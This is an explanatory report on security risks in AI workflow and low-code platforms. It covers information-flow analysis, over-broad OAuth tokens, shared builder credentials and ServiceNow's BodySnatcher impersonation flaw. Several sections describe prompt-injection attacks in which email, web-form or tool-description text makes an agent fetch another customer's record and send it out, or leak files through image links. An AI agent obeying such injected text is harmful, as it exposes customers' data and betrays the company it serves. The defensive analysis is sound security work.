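# Security threats in AI workflow automation and low-code platforms

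## How AI workflow platforms work and who builds on them

Low-code and no-code platforms let people automate office work by arranging ready-made blocks on a screen and filling in forms, with little or no programming. Companies were using them long before the current wave of AI, for example to copy web orders into an accounts system or to warn a manager when stock runs low. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how many established platforms have since added blocks that call a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model drafts replies to customers, summarises incoming messages or routes them to the right member of staff.

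The builders of these automations, known in the industry as "citizen developers", usually work in sales, finance or support and have no training in programming or security. Yet their automations can read a company's mail, query its customer records and write to people outside the company, which is why the platforms have become a security concern. Now that automations can use language models, an attacker may need only a well-worded email to exploit one.

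### What happens when a workflow runs

A workflow is a chain of steps, called nodes, that runs automatically after an event, called the trigger. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), a study of 6,003 public templates for the platform n8n, divides n8n's nodes into four types. Trigger nodes start the run and supply its first data. App nodes act in an outside service, for example by adding a row to a spreadsheet. Core nodes handle logic and are not tied to a particular service. An If node, for instance, can send large orders down one branch and small ones down another. AI cluster nodes come in groups, each with a main node, such as an agent, and attached parts, which may include a model, a memory and tools.

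A simple workflow can acknowledge customers' emails without using AI. The trigger node checks the mailbox at intervals (every 15 minutes in one Gmail template that Tang and colleagues describe) and turns each new message into a record with a sender, a subject and a body. The next node looks up the sender's address in the customer database. This requires a connector, which is the ready-made link between the platform and the database, and a credential that the database will accept. Together they make a connection. The builder signs in once, and the platform stores the credential and uses it for every later run, whether or not the builder is present. The database returns the customer's details, an If node checks for an open order, and a last node sends one of two replies that the builder wrote beforehand.

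n8n saves the whole arrangement as a text file that records the nodes, their settings and the links between them. Anyone who reads the file can list every path a message might take before the first message arrives.

### What a language model changes

A language model can be another fixed step in this chain. It receives a prompt, which in Weber's account combines a standing instruction, context and the current task, and it returns text. In the Gmail template, one model call sorts each message into a category such as high priority, inquiry or billing, another drafts a reply to suit the category, and the workflow saves the draft in the thread for a person to review. The model's answer determines which branch runs, but the builder defined all the branches. An email that fools the model gets the wrong label or a strange draft.

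An agent is a language model that chooses which of its permitted tools to use. The builder writes a goal in ordinary language and attaches a list of tools, each with a short description. As Weber points out, a model can only produce text, so it writes a call that names a tool and fills in the details. The surrounding system, which holds the credentials, carries out the call. The result goes into the next prompt, and the loop continues until the model judges the task complete. Nobody fixes the number or order of the calls in advance. The model doesn't need to see a password, which protects the password but does little to prevent misuse of the access it grants.

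The text that someone types into a tool's description field can determine whether the model picks that tool. Pluto Security, a security company, analyzed Microsoft's agent builder, Copilot Studio, in its own test environment and read the reasoning that the platform logs. In one session, the model picked a tool for a question about remote work, and the logged reason was the description text from the tool's settings.

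The support mailbox will serve as the running example. An employee in customer support builds a workflow triggered by each new email. An agent reads the email, looks up the sender in the customer database and sends a reply. The agent has two tools, one for the lookup and one for the reply, and the employee set up both connections by signing in. It ordinarily behaves like the acknowledgement workflow but writes better replies. In the acknowledgement workflow, the platform copied the sender's address into the lookup, so a customer's email could retrieve only that customer's record. Here the model writes both the search term and the reply. The search term will usually be the sender's address, but the design doesn't require it to be.

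Nor is the email the only outside text that can reach an agent. In Copilot Studio, Pluto Security counted five channels that feed the model before it answers:

- the user's own message
- responses from web addresses that the builder configured
- the instructions of other agents connected to this one
- descriptions of tools on servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common format in which services tell a model what functions they offer
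- public web pages, if the builder has switched on web search

The finished answer carries no mark of which channel a given sentence came from.

### Three kinds of platform

Business automation tools such as n8n, Zapier and Microsoft's Power Automate start with a workflow and add an AI model to it. Weber associates this class of product with trained end users, who know the business process well and the software moderately well. Zapier runs on its supplier's servers, while an organisation can install n8n on its own machines. Self-hosting keeps the data in-house, which suits bodies with strict data-protection duties, such as public administrations, but the organisation must also secure the server and install updates.

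Copilot Studio, Salesforce's Agentforce and ServiceNow's Now Assist are built around agents, which staff assemble on top of the documents, customer records and service tickets that the company already keeps with the same supplier. According to Pluto Security, a Copilot Studio builder can finish an agent in an afternoon by picking a model, pointing it at a document site, attaching some tools and publishing the result. Each of these steps settles a technical question that the builder may not know exists. At the time of the tests, for example, a single user message could pass through three different models by default, and each responded differently to hostile text. Weber also finds that products sold as copilots generally asked the user to confirm each step, whereas in products with the newer label "agent", the model tends to plan several steps itself and the user sees only the outcome.

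Langflow and Flowise are more technical. They are visual builders for model applications, built on programming frameworks. Weber describes such tools as aimed at developers, with more freedom in how models and tools are combined. Teams often run them on their own servers, some of which were first set up as experiments.

These categories overlap. For example, n8n has agent nodes, and a Copilot Studio agent can use a Power Automate workflow as a tool. The categories are still useful because they give a first idea of how much the builder is likely to know, who maintains the server, and where credentials are stored.

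### How widely organisations use them

Official statistics give only a rough upper bound on the use of these platforms. According to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which uses data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 20.0% of EU businesses used at least one AI technology in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. The share was above 60% in information and communication and generally below 12% in construction, transport, and accommodation and food. These figures cover all kinds of AI. TechRound reported that 3% of businesses in 2023 used software in Eurostat's nearest category, which covers tools that automate workflows or help with decisions. That figure is now old, and the category includes much software unrelated to low-code products.

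Suppliers' counts look very different. According to Microsoft figures for early 2025, relayed by the IT company Advania, 56 million people a month used the Power Platform, which includes Power Automate and Copilot Studio, and more than 230,000 organisations had used Copilot Studio. Advania's commentator suspected that many of the agents built with it were first experiments. Neowin's *Microsoft Q2 2026* reports Microsoft's later claim that over 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have active agents made with its low-code tools. Two months after the launch of Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, nearly 40 million agents were registered in it across tens of thousands of companies, according to UC Today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*. That averages between several hundred and a few thousand per company, but the total includes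 agents that professional developers built on Foundry, another Microsoft product, and registered agents are not necessarily in use. According to Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026), manufacturing, banking and software companies are among those running the most active agents, and the car industry and healthcare are among the fastest-growing users.

Surveys by vendors deserve less weight. ITPro reported that 95% of firms in a survey by App Builder, which sells a low-code product, had used low-code or no-code tools in the past year. A vendor's survey of technology leaders is a poor guide to businesses in general. In the EU, four-fifths of businesses used no AI in 2025. But if Microsoft's claim is true, most of the very largest companies already use agents of this kind, and those companies hold many people's records.

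### Four attackers, and the terms for what they do

It helps to sort attackers by what they can reach before the attack begins.

Almost anyone can email the support mailbox, and most of those people have no other way to affect the company. An outsider can attack through prompt injection, which means placing text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. A language model receives the employee's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text, whereas a database keeps commands and data apart by design. Only the model's training and any filters the platform adds keep it from mistaking the email for instructions. A successful injection hijacks the agent, making it use its legitimate access for the attacker's purpose. That purpose is often exfiltration, the movement of data out of an organisation to someone not entitled to it. In the support mailbox, the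 agent would look up a different customer and put that person's details in the reply.

An employee who can use a shared workflow is better placed to misuse it, and may not need to trick the agent. If the builder shares the support agent with the whole department, a colleague who has no account on the customer database can put questions to an agent that does have access. The request reaches the database through the stored connection, which doesn't identify the colleague. The colleague may not even think of the request as an attack.

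An attacker who can reach the platform's server can attack it directly, without going through the agent. The attacker may be a stranger on the internet, if the server is exposed to it, or an intruder already inside the company's network. The worst outcome is remote code execution, in which attackers run their own program on someone else's server over a network. On a workflow platform, this can expose every builder's stored credentials at once, so the loss extends well beyond one mailbox. Flaws that allow remote code execution usually receive a number in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 9.0 and above is critical. The base score reflects how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how much damage follows, but not how many attackers are using it. CVE numbers and CVSS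 scores apply only to flaws in products, so if a builder gives an agent far too much access, the workflow receives neither and no supplier issues a fix.

Builders install add-ons and models willingly, so a malicious supplier does not have to break in. The add-on may be a node published by a stranger, or a tool server whose descriptions the agent reads. A model can carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained or written into it that appears only on a particular cue, so ordinary testing does not reveal it. An attacker may also take over an honest supplier's account.

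Mistakes can cause plenty of harm without an attacker, and OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, keeps a separate list of the risks in what citizen developers build. The oldest principle for guarding against both mistakes and attacks is least privilege, which means giving a workflow only the access its task needs. The support agent needs to read one customer's record at a time. Signing in with the employee's own account is the quickest way to get the workflow running, but that account can probably read and change all the records.

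Two other controls apply to the workflow's design. An approval gate is a point where a workflow waits for a person to accept or refuse the next action. Weber notes that some systems place these gates on every run and others only where a decision is flagged as critical or the model's confidence is low; nobody inspects the workflow between gates. A connector policy is an administrator's rule on which connectors builders may use, or use together, in one workflow. It can keep the customer database from being connected to private webmail or a file-sharing site, but it cannot easily separate the database from the company's own mailbox, because answering customers requires both.

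## Tracing what data can flow where

Information-flow analysis can express a rule that a connector policy cannot, such as that a customer's record may go to that customer and to nobody else outside the company. The analyst labels every source and destination in a workflow with who may read it and who may write to it, then checks each link against two rules. This can be done without running the workflow. Researchers had tried the method on thousands of simple if-this-then-that rules years before builders began putting language models in the middle of workflows.

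### Two labels and two rules

Write R(x) for the set of people who may read x, and W(x) for the set who may write to x or set it off. When data moves from a source s to a destination d:

- the flow keeps secrecy if R(d) ⊆ R(s), so that everyone who can read the destination was already entitled to read the source
- the flow keeps integrity if W(s) ⊆ W(d), so that everyone who could have shaped the source is also entitled to control the destination

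A secrecy violation moves data to a place where at least one unauthorized reader can see it. An integrity violation lets someone control something they have no right to control. The secrecy rule comes from the Bell–LaPadula model and the integrity rule from the Biba model. *SPA* (2026) restates both of these classic computer security models for AI agents.

IFTTT (If This Then That) is a consumer platform whose workflows originally had one trigger and one action. *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) gives real examples of both violations. One workflow posts each new photo from the owner's phone to a public album. R(s) is the owner alone and R(d) is everybody, so secrecy fails. Another workflow copies every email attachment to the owner's cloud folder. Anyone can send an attachment, but only the owner should be able to put files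 in the folder, so integrity fails. A malicious file could then spread to every device that syncs with the folder.

Many steps combine data from several sources. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for who can read and write the result. Only people who may read both x and y may read their combination, so its readers are R(x) ∩ R(y). Anyone who could have influenced either x or y could have influenced the combination, so its writers are W(x) ∪ W(y). Combining data can therefore remove readers and add writers, but never the reverse.

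### Two studies of IFTTT

Surbatovich and colleagues collected all the workflows, then known as recipes, that IFTTT users had published by May 2016. After removing duplicates, they had 19,323 recipes built from 876 triggers and 470 actions, and they labelled each trigger and action by hand. They could not know who lived in a given house or shared a given folder, so they used broad groups instead of names. The four secrecy labels were private, people physically nearby, a limited online audience such as Facebook friends, and the public. The six integrity labels included the same nearby and limited online groups, along with "trusted" for the user alone and "untrusted" for anyone. The other two were "trusted other", for sources that outsiders can hardly manipulate, such as weather reports, and "untrusted group", for events that strangers could bring about together, such as a popular vote on a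 forum.

These labels have an order, written ⊑, that runs from public up to private for secrecy and from trusted up to untrusted for integrity. A recipe passes only if label(trigger) ⊑ label(action) for both secrecy and integrity. Neither people nearby nor online friends are a subset of the other group, so a flow between them fails in either direction. When a label depended on an unknown setting, the researchers assigned several labels and counted a "maybe" violation if some combination broke a rule.

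They found that 9,637 recipes, or 49.9%, were potentially unsafe. Of all recipes, 22.9% violated only integrity, 16.7% only secrecy, and 10.3% both. Excluding uncertain violations, the total falls to 37.0%. Two of the researchers then examined 200 flagged recipes for potential harm and judged just over a third harmless. The most common integrity violation, in which a reputable source such as a newspaper's website controls something belonging to the user, was usually harmless. Based on the researchers' judgments, slightly under a third of all recipes could plausibly harm someone.

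Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) arrived at a far lower estimate in *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*. They collected the 732 applets (IFTTT's later name for recipes) that 28 people had installed, and split those with several actions to get 743 rules. With updated labels, the automatic analysis flagged 57% of the rules, slightly more than before. The team then read the users' titles for their applets and surveyed the users. Only about a tenth of the secrecy violations (just over 3% of all rules) could realistically do harm. The same was true of just under a fifth of the integrity violations (8.6% of all rules), and many of those only started another automation whose effects the team could not assess.

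The difference comes mostly from what each team knew. The 2017 researchers had to assume that a cloud folder might be shared. The later team asked owners about 41 rules that used cloud storage, and every owner said nobody else had access. Of the 319 rules with integrity violations, 204 only wrote a log entry or notified the user. Many rules that "send an email" sent it to their own author. The later study also set a higher threshold for harm. In 2017 a recipe counted as innocuous only if any harm seemed far-fetched, whereas Cobb and colleagues also discounted risks that people run anyway, such as a bystander glancing at a phone notification.

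The 2017 figure is sound as a count of possible flows but much too high as an estimate of harm. The 2020 figures come from a weak sample of 28 people, 27 of them men, recruited on home-automation forums that anyone seriously harmed by an applet may already have left. Later work has tried to add the missing context to the analysis. Saeidi, Calvert and colleagues (2022), in *If This Context Then That Concern*, point to where a device is and who can observe the result. *Learning Personalized and Context-Aware Violation Detection Rules* reports predicting secrecy violations with an F1 score of 0.91 and integrity violations with 0.75. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

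These findings offer little reassurance about a business mailbox. The 2020 rules were mostly harmless because strangers rarely supplied the input and the output rarely went to anyone but the owner. Only 19 of the 743 rules started from an incoming message. A support workflow always starts from one, replies to people outside the company, and handles records about people who had no say in its design.

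### The support mailbox with fixed rules

The company knows who its customers are, so named people can replace the broad groups. Suppose there are two customers, A and B, and A writes to the support mailbox.

| Item | Who may read it | Who may write it or set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Email from A's address | A, support staff | anyone |
| A's record | A, support staff | support staff |
| B's record | B, support staff | support staff |
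| Company email to A | A, support staff | support staff |

In the acknowledgement workflow, the sender's address selects a record, and the record selects one of the two prewritten replies. The reply depends on both the email and the record, so the people entitled to learn from it are {A, staff} ∩ {A, staff} = {A, staff}. A company email to A has the same readers, so secrecy holds. This is true even if a stranger forged A's address, provided the workflow replies to the address it looked up, because the reply then goes to the real A.

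The workflow violates integrity because an email that anyone can write triggers mail in the company's name, which only staff should be able to send. An automatic acknowledgement is meant to do this, and the builder can accept the violation because the stranger controls only an address and, through it, which of two harmless texts is sent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the established term "endorsement" for such a deliberate exception. The matching exception for secrecy, a decision to release particular sensitive data, is called "declassification".

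Even when a model only sorts the mail, a misleading email can end up on the wrong branch. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which studies agents that follow a plan fixed in advance, calls this branch steering. Hostile data can affect which existing path a run takes, but it cannot add a path, so the builder can still list every flow and judge each one.

### The support mailbox with an agent

When an agent does the lookup and reply, the model writes both the search term and the reply. If the reply tool has a recipient field, the model fills that in too.

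Nobody can say reliably which part of a model's input produced which part of its output. Costa and colleagues therefore apply the mixing rule to everything the agent has read so far, and attach the result to whatever it writes next. Suppose A's email contains a prompt injection that leads the agent to look up B:

1. The agent reads the email. Its context now has readers {A, staff} and writers "anyone".
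2. The agent writes a search term. The term inherits the label "anyone", so a stranger may have chosen whose record the database returns.
3. B's record arrives. The readers shrink to {A, staff} ∩ {B, staff}, which leaves only {staff}.
4. The agent replies to A. The readers of that email are {A, staff}, and A is not in {staff}, so the reply violates secrecy. It violates integrity too, since anyone may have shaped its wording.

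With a legitimate email, the agent looks up A's own record and secrecy holds throughout. The two runs have the same nodes, connections and permissions and differ only in one search term, which the model writes while the workflow is running. The email was only data in the acknowledgement workflow, but here it can also determine which data the agent fetches and where that data goes. Restricting the agent to answering only the sender would help less than it seems to, because the sender is the attacker here.

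An analyst working from the design has to assume the worst case, in which data from every source the agent may read can reach every destination it may write to. A workflow with fixed rules has only the flows the builder drew, but an agent with m sources and n destinations has m × n possible flows. With five sources and four destinations, there are 20, and attaching one tool that writes to a fifth destination adds five more.

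Tang and colleagues found that in 68.32% of the public n8n templates they studied, a model's output could reach an external action, such as sending a message or writing to a database, without any human approval that they could detect. They found an approval step on such a path in 2.78% of the templates. They did not check whether text from strangers enters the model, so these figures don't measure how many workflows are vulnerable.

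In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied an automation platform used by software developers rather than office staff. They traced text that outsiders can write, such as bug reports, to agents and to scripts that act on an agent's output. Their tool reported 519 potential vulnerabilities across 13,392 workflows, and they confirmed that 496 were exploitable. That share is far higher than in the IFTTT analyses, probably because the tool looked for one dangerous kind of flow instead of every breach of the two rules. Exploitability is also a weaker standard than the realistic harm that Cobb and colleagues required.

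Applying the full rules strictly to an agent brings the false alarms back. Each new item the agent reads can only shrink the set of permitted readers, so an agent that reads widely may soon be unable to write to anyone. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their simulations showed that a better arrangement of agents reduces it but cannot fully prevent it. Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the excess labels this way in tests with a small model, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. Such estimates matter most to defences that enforce flow rules at run time, where a false alarm blocks real work.

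### What the labels leave out

Labels describe who may read or write data, regardless of its content. If the agent falsely tells A that a refund is on its way, the secrecy check passes because A is allowed to receive messages about their own order. The integrity check can't distinguish the false reply because every reply the agent sends already violates the integrity rule.

Labels that are too broad can also hide a leak. An analyst who labels both the whole database and outgoing mail "customers and staff" will not notice when B's details go to A. Cobb and colleagues found this problem in home automation, where 224 of the rules that passed the secrecy check had the same group label on trigger and action, although the two groups did not necessarily contain the same people.

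The labels also don't record what the builder intended. Someone who posts a daily step count to Twitter probably means to, and a company may have good reason to send a customer's address to a courier. Both count as secrecy violations unless someone marks them as exceptions. As Tang and colleagues note, an analyst can't determine a user's intent from the workflow's file, so the analyst has to ask the builder, who may never have thought about it.

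Information can leak without anyone copying it. Both texts in the acknowledgement workflow existed before the email arrived, but the choice between them reveals to the recipient whether an order is open. The labelling above counted that choice as a flow. Many practical systems don't, including the one Costa and colleagues built, which tracks direct movements of data but not what an observer could infer from the agent's decisions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that this kind of guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are for an agent, which may treat any sentence it reads as an instruction.

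Some harms occur without a forbidden flow. Four of the 28 IFTTT users reported problems with their applets, all caused by malfunctions or wrong settings. In one case, a phone registered the wrong location and its owner's front door unlocked while he was at Disneyland. Cobb and colleagues also found that 22% of the rules could record the activities of other people, such as relatives and neighbours, and about a third of those rules had passed both checks.

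Finally, the analysis assumes that the workflow does what its description says and that the platform can be trusted. Bastys, Balliu and Sabelfeld (2018), in *If This Then What?*, found that 30% of 279,828 IFTTT applets could leak private data if their makers were malicious, through code and settings that users could not inspect. They proposed making each applet either wholly private or wholly public, which would rule out a support workflow that reads customer records and writes to outsiders. An attacker who takes over the platform can also ignore the workflows as drawn, because the access tokens stored there permit far more than the workflows need, as *Decoupled-IFTTT* (2017) showed.

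## Stored connections and borrowed identities

An access token is a string of characters that an online service accepts in place of a login. Platforms mostly obtain tokens through OAuth, a standard procedure for letting one company's software act in a user's account with another. In *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues surveyed seven platforms, including Zapier and the product that later became Power Automate, and found that all seven relied mainly on OAuth.

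### How a platform gets a token and keeps it

Suppose a builder connects a mailbox. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The connector's developer registers it with the mail service in advance. The service issues an identifier and a secret, which the platform later uses to prove who it is.
2. When the builder clicks to connect, the platform sends the mail service its identifier and a scope, which states how much access it wants. The service asks the builder to sign in and approve the request.
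3. If the builder approves, the service sends the platform a short authorization code.
4. The platform exchanges the code, along with its identifier and secret, for an access token.

The builder types the password only on the mail service's own page, so the platform never receives it. But the service accepts the token from anyone who presents it. Tokens often last a long time, and a platform can renew an expired one with other stored information. A workflow that its builder has long forgotten can therefore still read the mailbox.

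Every new connection adds a token to the same store. IFTTT had 11 million users when Fernandes and colleagues wrote, and a break-in at its cloud service would have exposed all their tokens. A company's own n8n server holds far fewer tokens, but together they may give access to the mailbox, the customer database and the accounts system. An attacker who reaches the store through a flaw in the server or a malicious node can use the tokens without knowing anyone's password.

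### Tokens that permit more than the workflow does

The same group measured how much unnecessary access IFTTT had. They obtained tokens with the same privileges as IFTTT's and tested all 941 operations that 24 services offered to outside software. *Decoupled-IFTTT* reported that 18 of the 24 connectors (75%) could reach operations that none of their triggers or actions needed. For example, IFTTT had left out an action for deleting Google Drive files because it seemed too risky, but its Google Drive token could still delete them.

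The 75% applies only to the 24 connectors the researchers examined in depth. IFTTT had 297 at the time, and the researchers could test only 69 from outside. Sixteen of the 24 controlled physical devices, and ten of those had too much access. The other eight were purely online services, the kind an office workflow uses, and all eight had too much access. The sample is small and about ten years old, but it gives no reason to think that office connectors are safer.

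Reading the approval screen carefully would not have helped much. Of 128 services whose screens the team examined, 101 had good or acceptable explanations of the requested access, but 122 only let the user accept or refuse the whole request.

Fernandes and colleagues trace the excess to two causes. Many services offer only broad scopes, because they designed those scopes for every kind of outside software. Platforms also ask for approval once per service rather than once per workflow. This spares the user repeated prompts, but the first request has to cover everything the connector might ever do.

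The proposed remedy moves the check from the platform to the services. Each workflow gets its own token, which permits one operation with fixed details, such as sending mail to one particular address. Before acting, the service also requires signed proof that the triggering event happened recently and that nobody has altered its data in transit. An app on the user's phone keeps the broad token and uses it to fetch the narrow tokens without further prompts. An attacker who took over the platform could then run only workflows that users had made, and only when their triggers had actually fired.

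This suits the acknowledgement workflow. It is harder to apply to the support agent, which writes its own search terms. In principle, the database could still reject any search term except the sender's address in the signed email. That would stop customer A's message from retrieving customer B's record, but it would also stop the agent from helping a customer who writes from a new address.

In tests, the scheme added less than 15 milliseconds to each run and reduced throughput by 2.5%. Coordination is a bigger drawback, because every connected service has to adopt the new tokens and every user has to install a trusted app. The scheme also doesn't stop a compromised platform from reading the data that passes through it.

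### Two employees and one database

A token can also give too much access without a break-in, when a builder shares an agent that runs on the builder's own connection. Suppose Ruth, in customer support, can read and edit every record in the customer database, while Owen, in marketing, has no account on it. Ruth builds an agent whose only tool looks up a customer by name. She connects the tool by signing in as herself and shares the agent with the whole company.

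Owen asks the agent for a former neighbour's phone number. The model calls the lookup tool, the platform attaches Ruth's token, and the database checks whether Ruth may read the record. She has permission, so Owen gets the number, and the database logs the read under Ruth's name. The platform may have kept Owen's conversation, but an investigator who starts from the database will go to Ruth first.

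Owen has no permissions in the database himself, but through the agent he can now perform any operation that the database permits Ruth to perform and the agent's tools offer. Because the tools limit which of Ruth's permissions he can use, Microsoft's (2026) warning that every user of such an agent inherits the builder's permissions is slightly too strong. Ruth's tool only looks things up, so Owen can't edit anything. If she had attached a connector with all its operations, he could have changed records in her name.

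The agent could instead run as the current user or as a service account, which belongs to a task rather than a person.

| The agent runs as | What Owen can do | Name in the database log | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | P(Ruth) ∩ T | Ruth | Colleagues get access that the database's owner never gave them |
| The current user | P(Owen) ∩ T, which is nothing | Owen | Everyone needs an account and has to sign in |
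| A service account | P(account) ∩ T | The account | Someone has to set it up and maintain it, and the log doesn't identify the user |

Running as the current user works here because the database denies Owen access but still lets Ruth's colleagues in support use it under their own names. But this requires a user to be present, and the support mailbox automation runs when a customer writes, who has no account on the database. It also requires a channel that can handle the sign-in. Microsoft's list of channels where Copilot Studio supports this includes Teams, SharePoint and custom websites, but not mobile apps.

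A service account works unattended and keeps working after Ruth leaves. An administrator can restrict it to reading the few fields that the replies need, which Ruth can't do with her own account. However, Ruth probably can't create a service account without the IT department's help, and the account gives the same access to everyone who can use the agent. If several workflows share the account, it needs every permission that any of them requires.

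Builders sometimes use their own credentials for a connection because this gets around users' missing permissions. In a Copilot Studio tutorial, Pentyala (2025) presents the builder's credentials as a way to let users retrieve data from a database they cannot access. Duffy (2026) wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow through his own read-only access, and reported on a Microsoft forum that the same setting had solved his problem. Both uses may be reasonable, but the setting lets the builder decide who sees the data, a decision normally made by whoever runs the database.

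### What Copilot Studio does by default

Microsoft calls the two settings "end-user" and "maker-provided" credentials. According to Microsoft, end-user credentials are the default for connectors and flows, and a builder who switches to maker-provided credentials gets a warning before publishing. Microsoft also says builders can choose either setting unless an administrator removes one. Microsoft set 25 August 2026 as the general release date for the control that blocks maker-provided credentials, according to a company notice relayed by the IT firm itelio. The control is off by default.

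In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, says instead that a tool's connection uses the creator's credentials by default. Microsoft's February 2026 post on common mistakes gives end-user credentials as the default but also describes the builder's credentials as "the default setting of certain tools", so it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

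Microsoft's settings documentation better reflects what a builder sees when adding a connector today. Maxwell-Stewart may still be right about many agents in use, because the default never mattered for some of them. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, an event trigger can use only the builder's credentials, and an agent that runs unattended needs those credentials for every tool that requires a login. Such agents fail if the builder's credentials are blocked.

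That restriction is loosening. Another notice relayed by itelio announced a public preview, from 30 July 2026, of triggers that run on end users' credentials, which let a shared agent work for an employee in the background. This helps with tasks that belong to one employee, but the support mailbox would still need a stored connection from someone inside the company.

### BodySnatcher

Running an agent as the current user is safe only if the platform has correctly established who that user is. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider could act as any user of ServiceNow's platform with only that user's email address. He named the flaw BodySnatcher. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), its entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

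In AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, Costello explains the flaw. ServiceNow's chatbot can take messages from outside programs such as Slack. The program authenticates with a secret, and the platform then links the message's sender to a ServiceNow account. When ServiceNow added AI agents, it shipped new integrations in which both steps were weak. They used the same secret on every customer's system, so anyone who learned it could use it on all of them. The platform also linked the sender to whichever account matched the email address in the message, without requiring a password or a second login factor.

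On its own, this let an attacker do little more than message support staff in somebody else's name, with no way to read the reply. The agents made it critical, because an impostor could run any active agent the impersonated person was allowed to use, even one the company had never made available in a chat channel. ServiceNow had also supplied customers with an example agent that could create records in any table. In a test, Costello posed as an administrator, had this agent create a new account and give it administrator rights, and then logged in with it.

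The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but this gave no protection because the platform treated Costello's approvals as the administrator's. He could send them even though he never saw the agent's questions.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts by changing the secret and removing the example agent. It also gave updates to customers who run the software themselves. The flaw was made public on 12 January 2026. According to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, the company said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in its note on the catalogue entry. These statements don't rule out exploitation, since an impostor's actions would appear under the victim's name.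 Attackers do seem to have used a separate ServiceNow flaw, which the company patched on hosted systems in June 2026, as reported in SecurityWeek's *ServiceNow Patches Vulnerability Exploited Against Some Customers*.

AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow, and its description of BodySnatcher as the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far is partly marketing. Its advice is more useful. It recommends requiring a second login factor when the platform links accounts, reviewing agents before they go live, and switching off unused ones, because a customer can recreate the same weakness by combining a careless integration with a powerful agent.

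### When the builder moves on

Suppose Ruth moves to the purchasing department. If the company leaves her database access in place, the support agent keeps using it. If her new job gives her wider access to the same database, the agent may gain that access too. If the company removes her access, the agent stops working, and her old team may first hear about it from customers. The team then has a reason to ask the company to restore her access.

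Among ten mistakes it repeatedly sees, Microsoft lists dormant connections and "orphaned" agents, whose owners have left or lost their accounts, though it gives no figures. An agent that nobody has used for months still responds if someone calls it. Administrators can look for such agents in the platform's inventory and quarantine them while checking whether anyone needs them.

Microsoft now also gives agents their own identities in Entra, its directory of users and software. Microsoft says Copilot Studio has automatically created one for each new agent since 18 March 2026, unless the organisation opted out. Administrators can then use sign-in and audit logs to trace actions to a particular agent and, with extra licences, set conditions on its access. Microsoft also publishes instructions for using these identities with n8n and agents on Amazon's Bedrock service.

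Giving an agent its own identity in the directory doesn't necessarily change whose account it uses. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that agents outside Teams still call connectors through the older authentication process. Administrators can see which connectors such an agent is set up to use, but the access conditions they set on its identity don't yet apply to those calls. Custom connectors and Model Context Protocol servers don't appear among the listed permissions. Ruth's agent could therefore have its own entry in Entra and still query the database as Ruth. A preview feature comes closer to solving her problem by letting an administrator create a user for the agent in Dataverse, the Power Platform's database, and assign that user its own security roles.

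Republishing an older agent doesn't give it an identity. A builder has to recreate the agent and reconnect everything by hand. Microsoft advises against doing this for heavily used agents until it offers an automatic method, so the agents a company depends on most may be the last to get an identity.

Each new identity also has a sponsor, the person or group responsible for the agent. By default, this is the agent's owner. Microsoft can transfer the role when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves. Simform, an IT services company, points out that this happens only if an administrator has set up the transfer and the directory lists the sponsor's manager. Otherwise, the listed sponsor may no longer work at the organization.

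## How outsiders' text takes over an agent and extracts data

Owen worked for the company, but a stranger can also get text to its agent by writing to the support mailbox. Since 2025, security researchers have repeatedly used channels like this to extract customer records from test agents on Microsoft's and Salesforce's platforms, without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

### From an incoming email to a leaked record

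The leak of customer B's record to customer A had four stages: the attacker's text arrived, it entered the model's prompt, the agent fetched the record, and the agent sent it to the attacker in a reply. The employee had authorised every type of operation involved. The database received a valid token and the mail service received an ordinary request to send a reply, so neither could detect that the attacker had chosen the search term.

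Hostile text can also arrive through a support ticket or a web form, and it may not take effect immediately. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that copies whatever people type into a public form into the company's customer records. An instruction submitted on Monday may have no effect until Thursday, when an employee asks an agent to go through the week's new enquiries. By then it is stored in an internal system and looks like the company's own data.

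It can be harder to spot how data leaves an agent than how an outsider's text gets in. An email tool is the obvious route, but pictures can also leak data. When a program displays a message containing a picture stored on another server, it requests the picture from that server, and the request can carry data with it. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) discusses a Microsoft product that let agents email the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could contain outside pictures, so opening one could send an attacker links for downloading the user's files. Blocking every outside recipient would not have prevented this.

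### Three conditions

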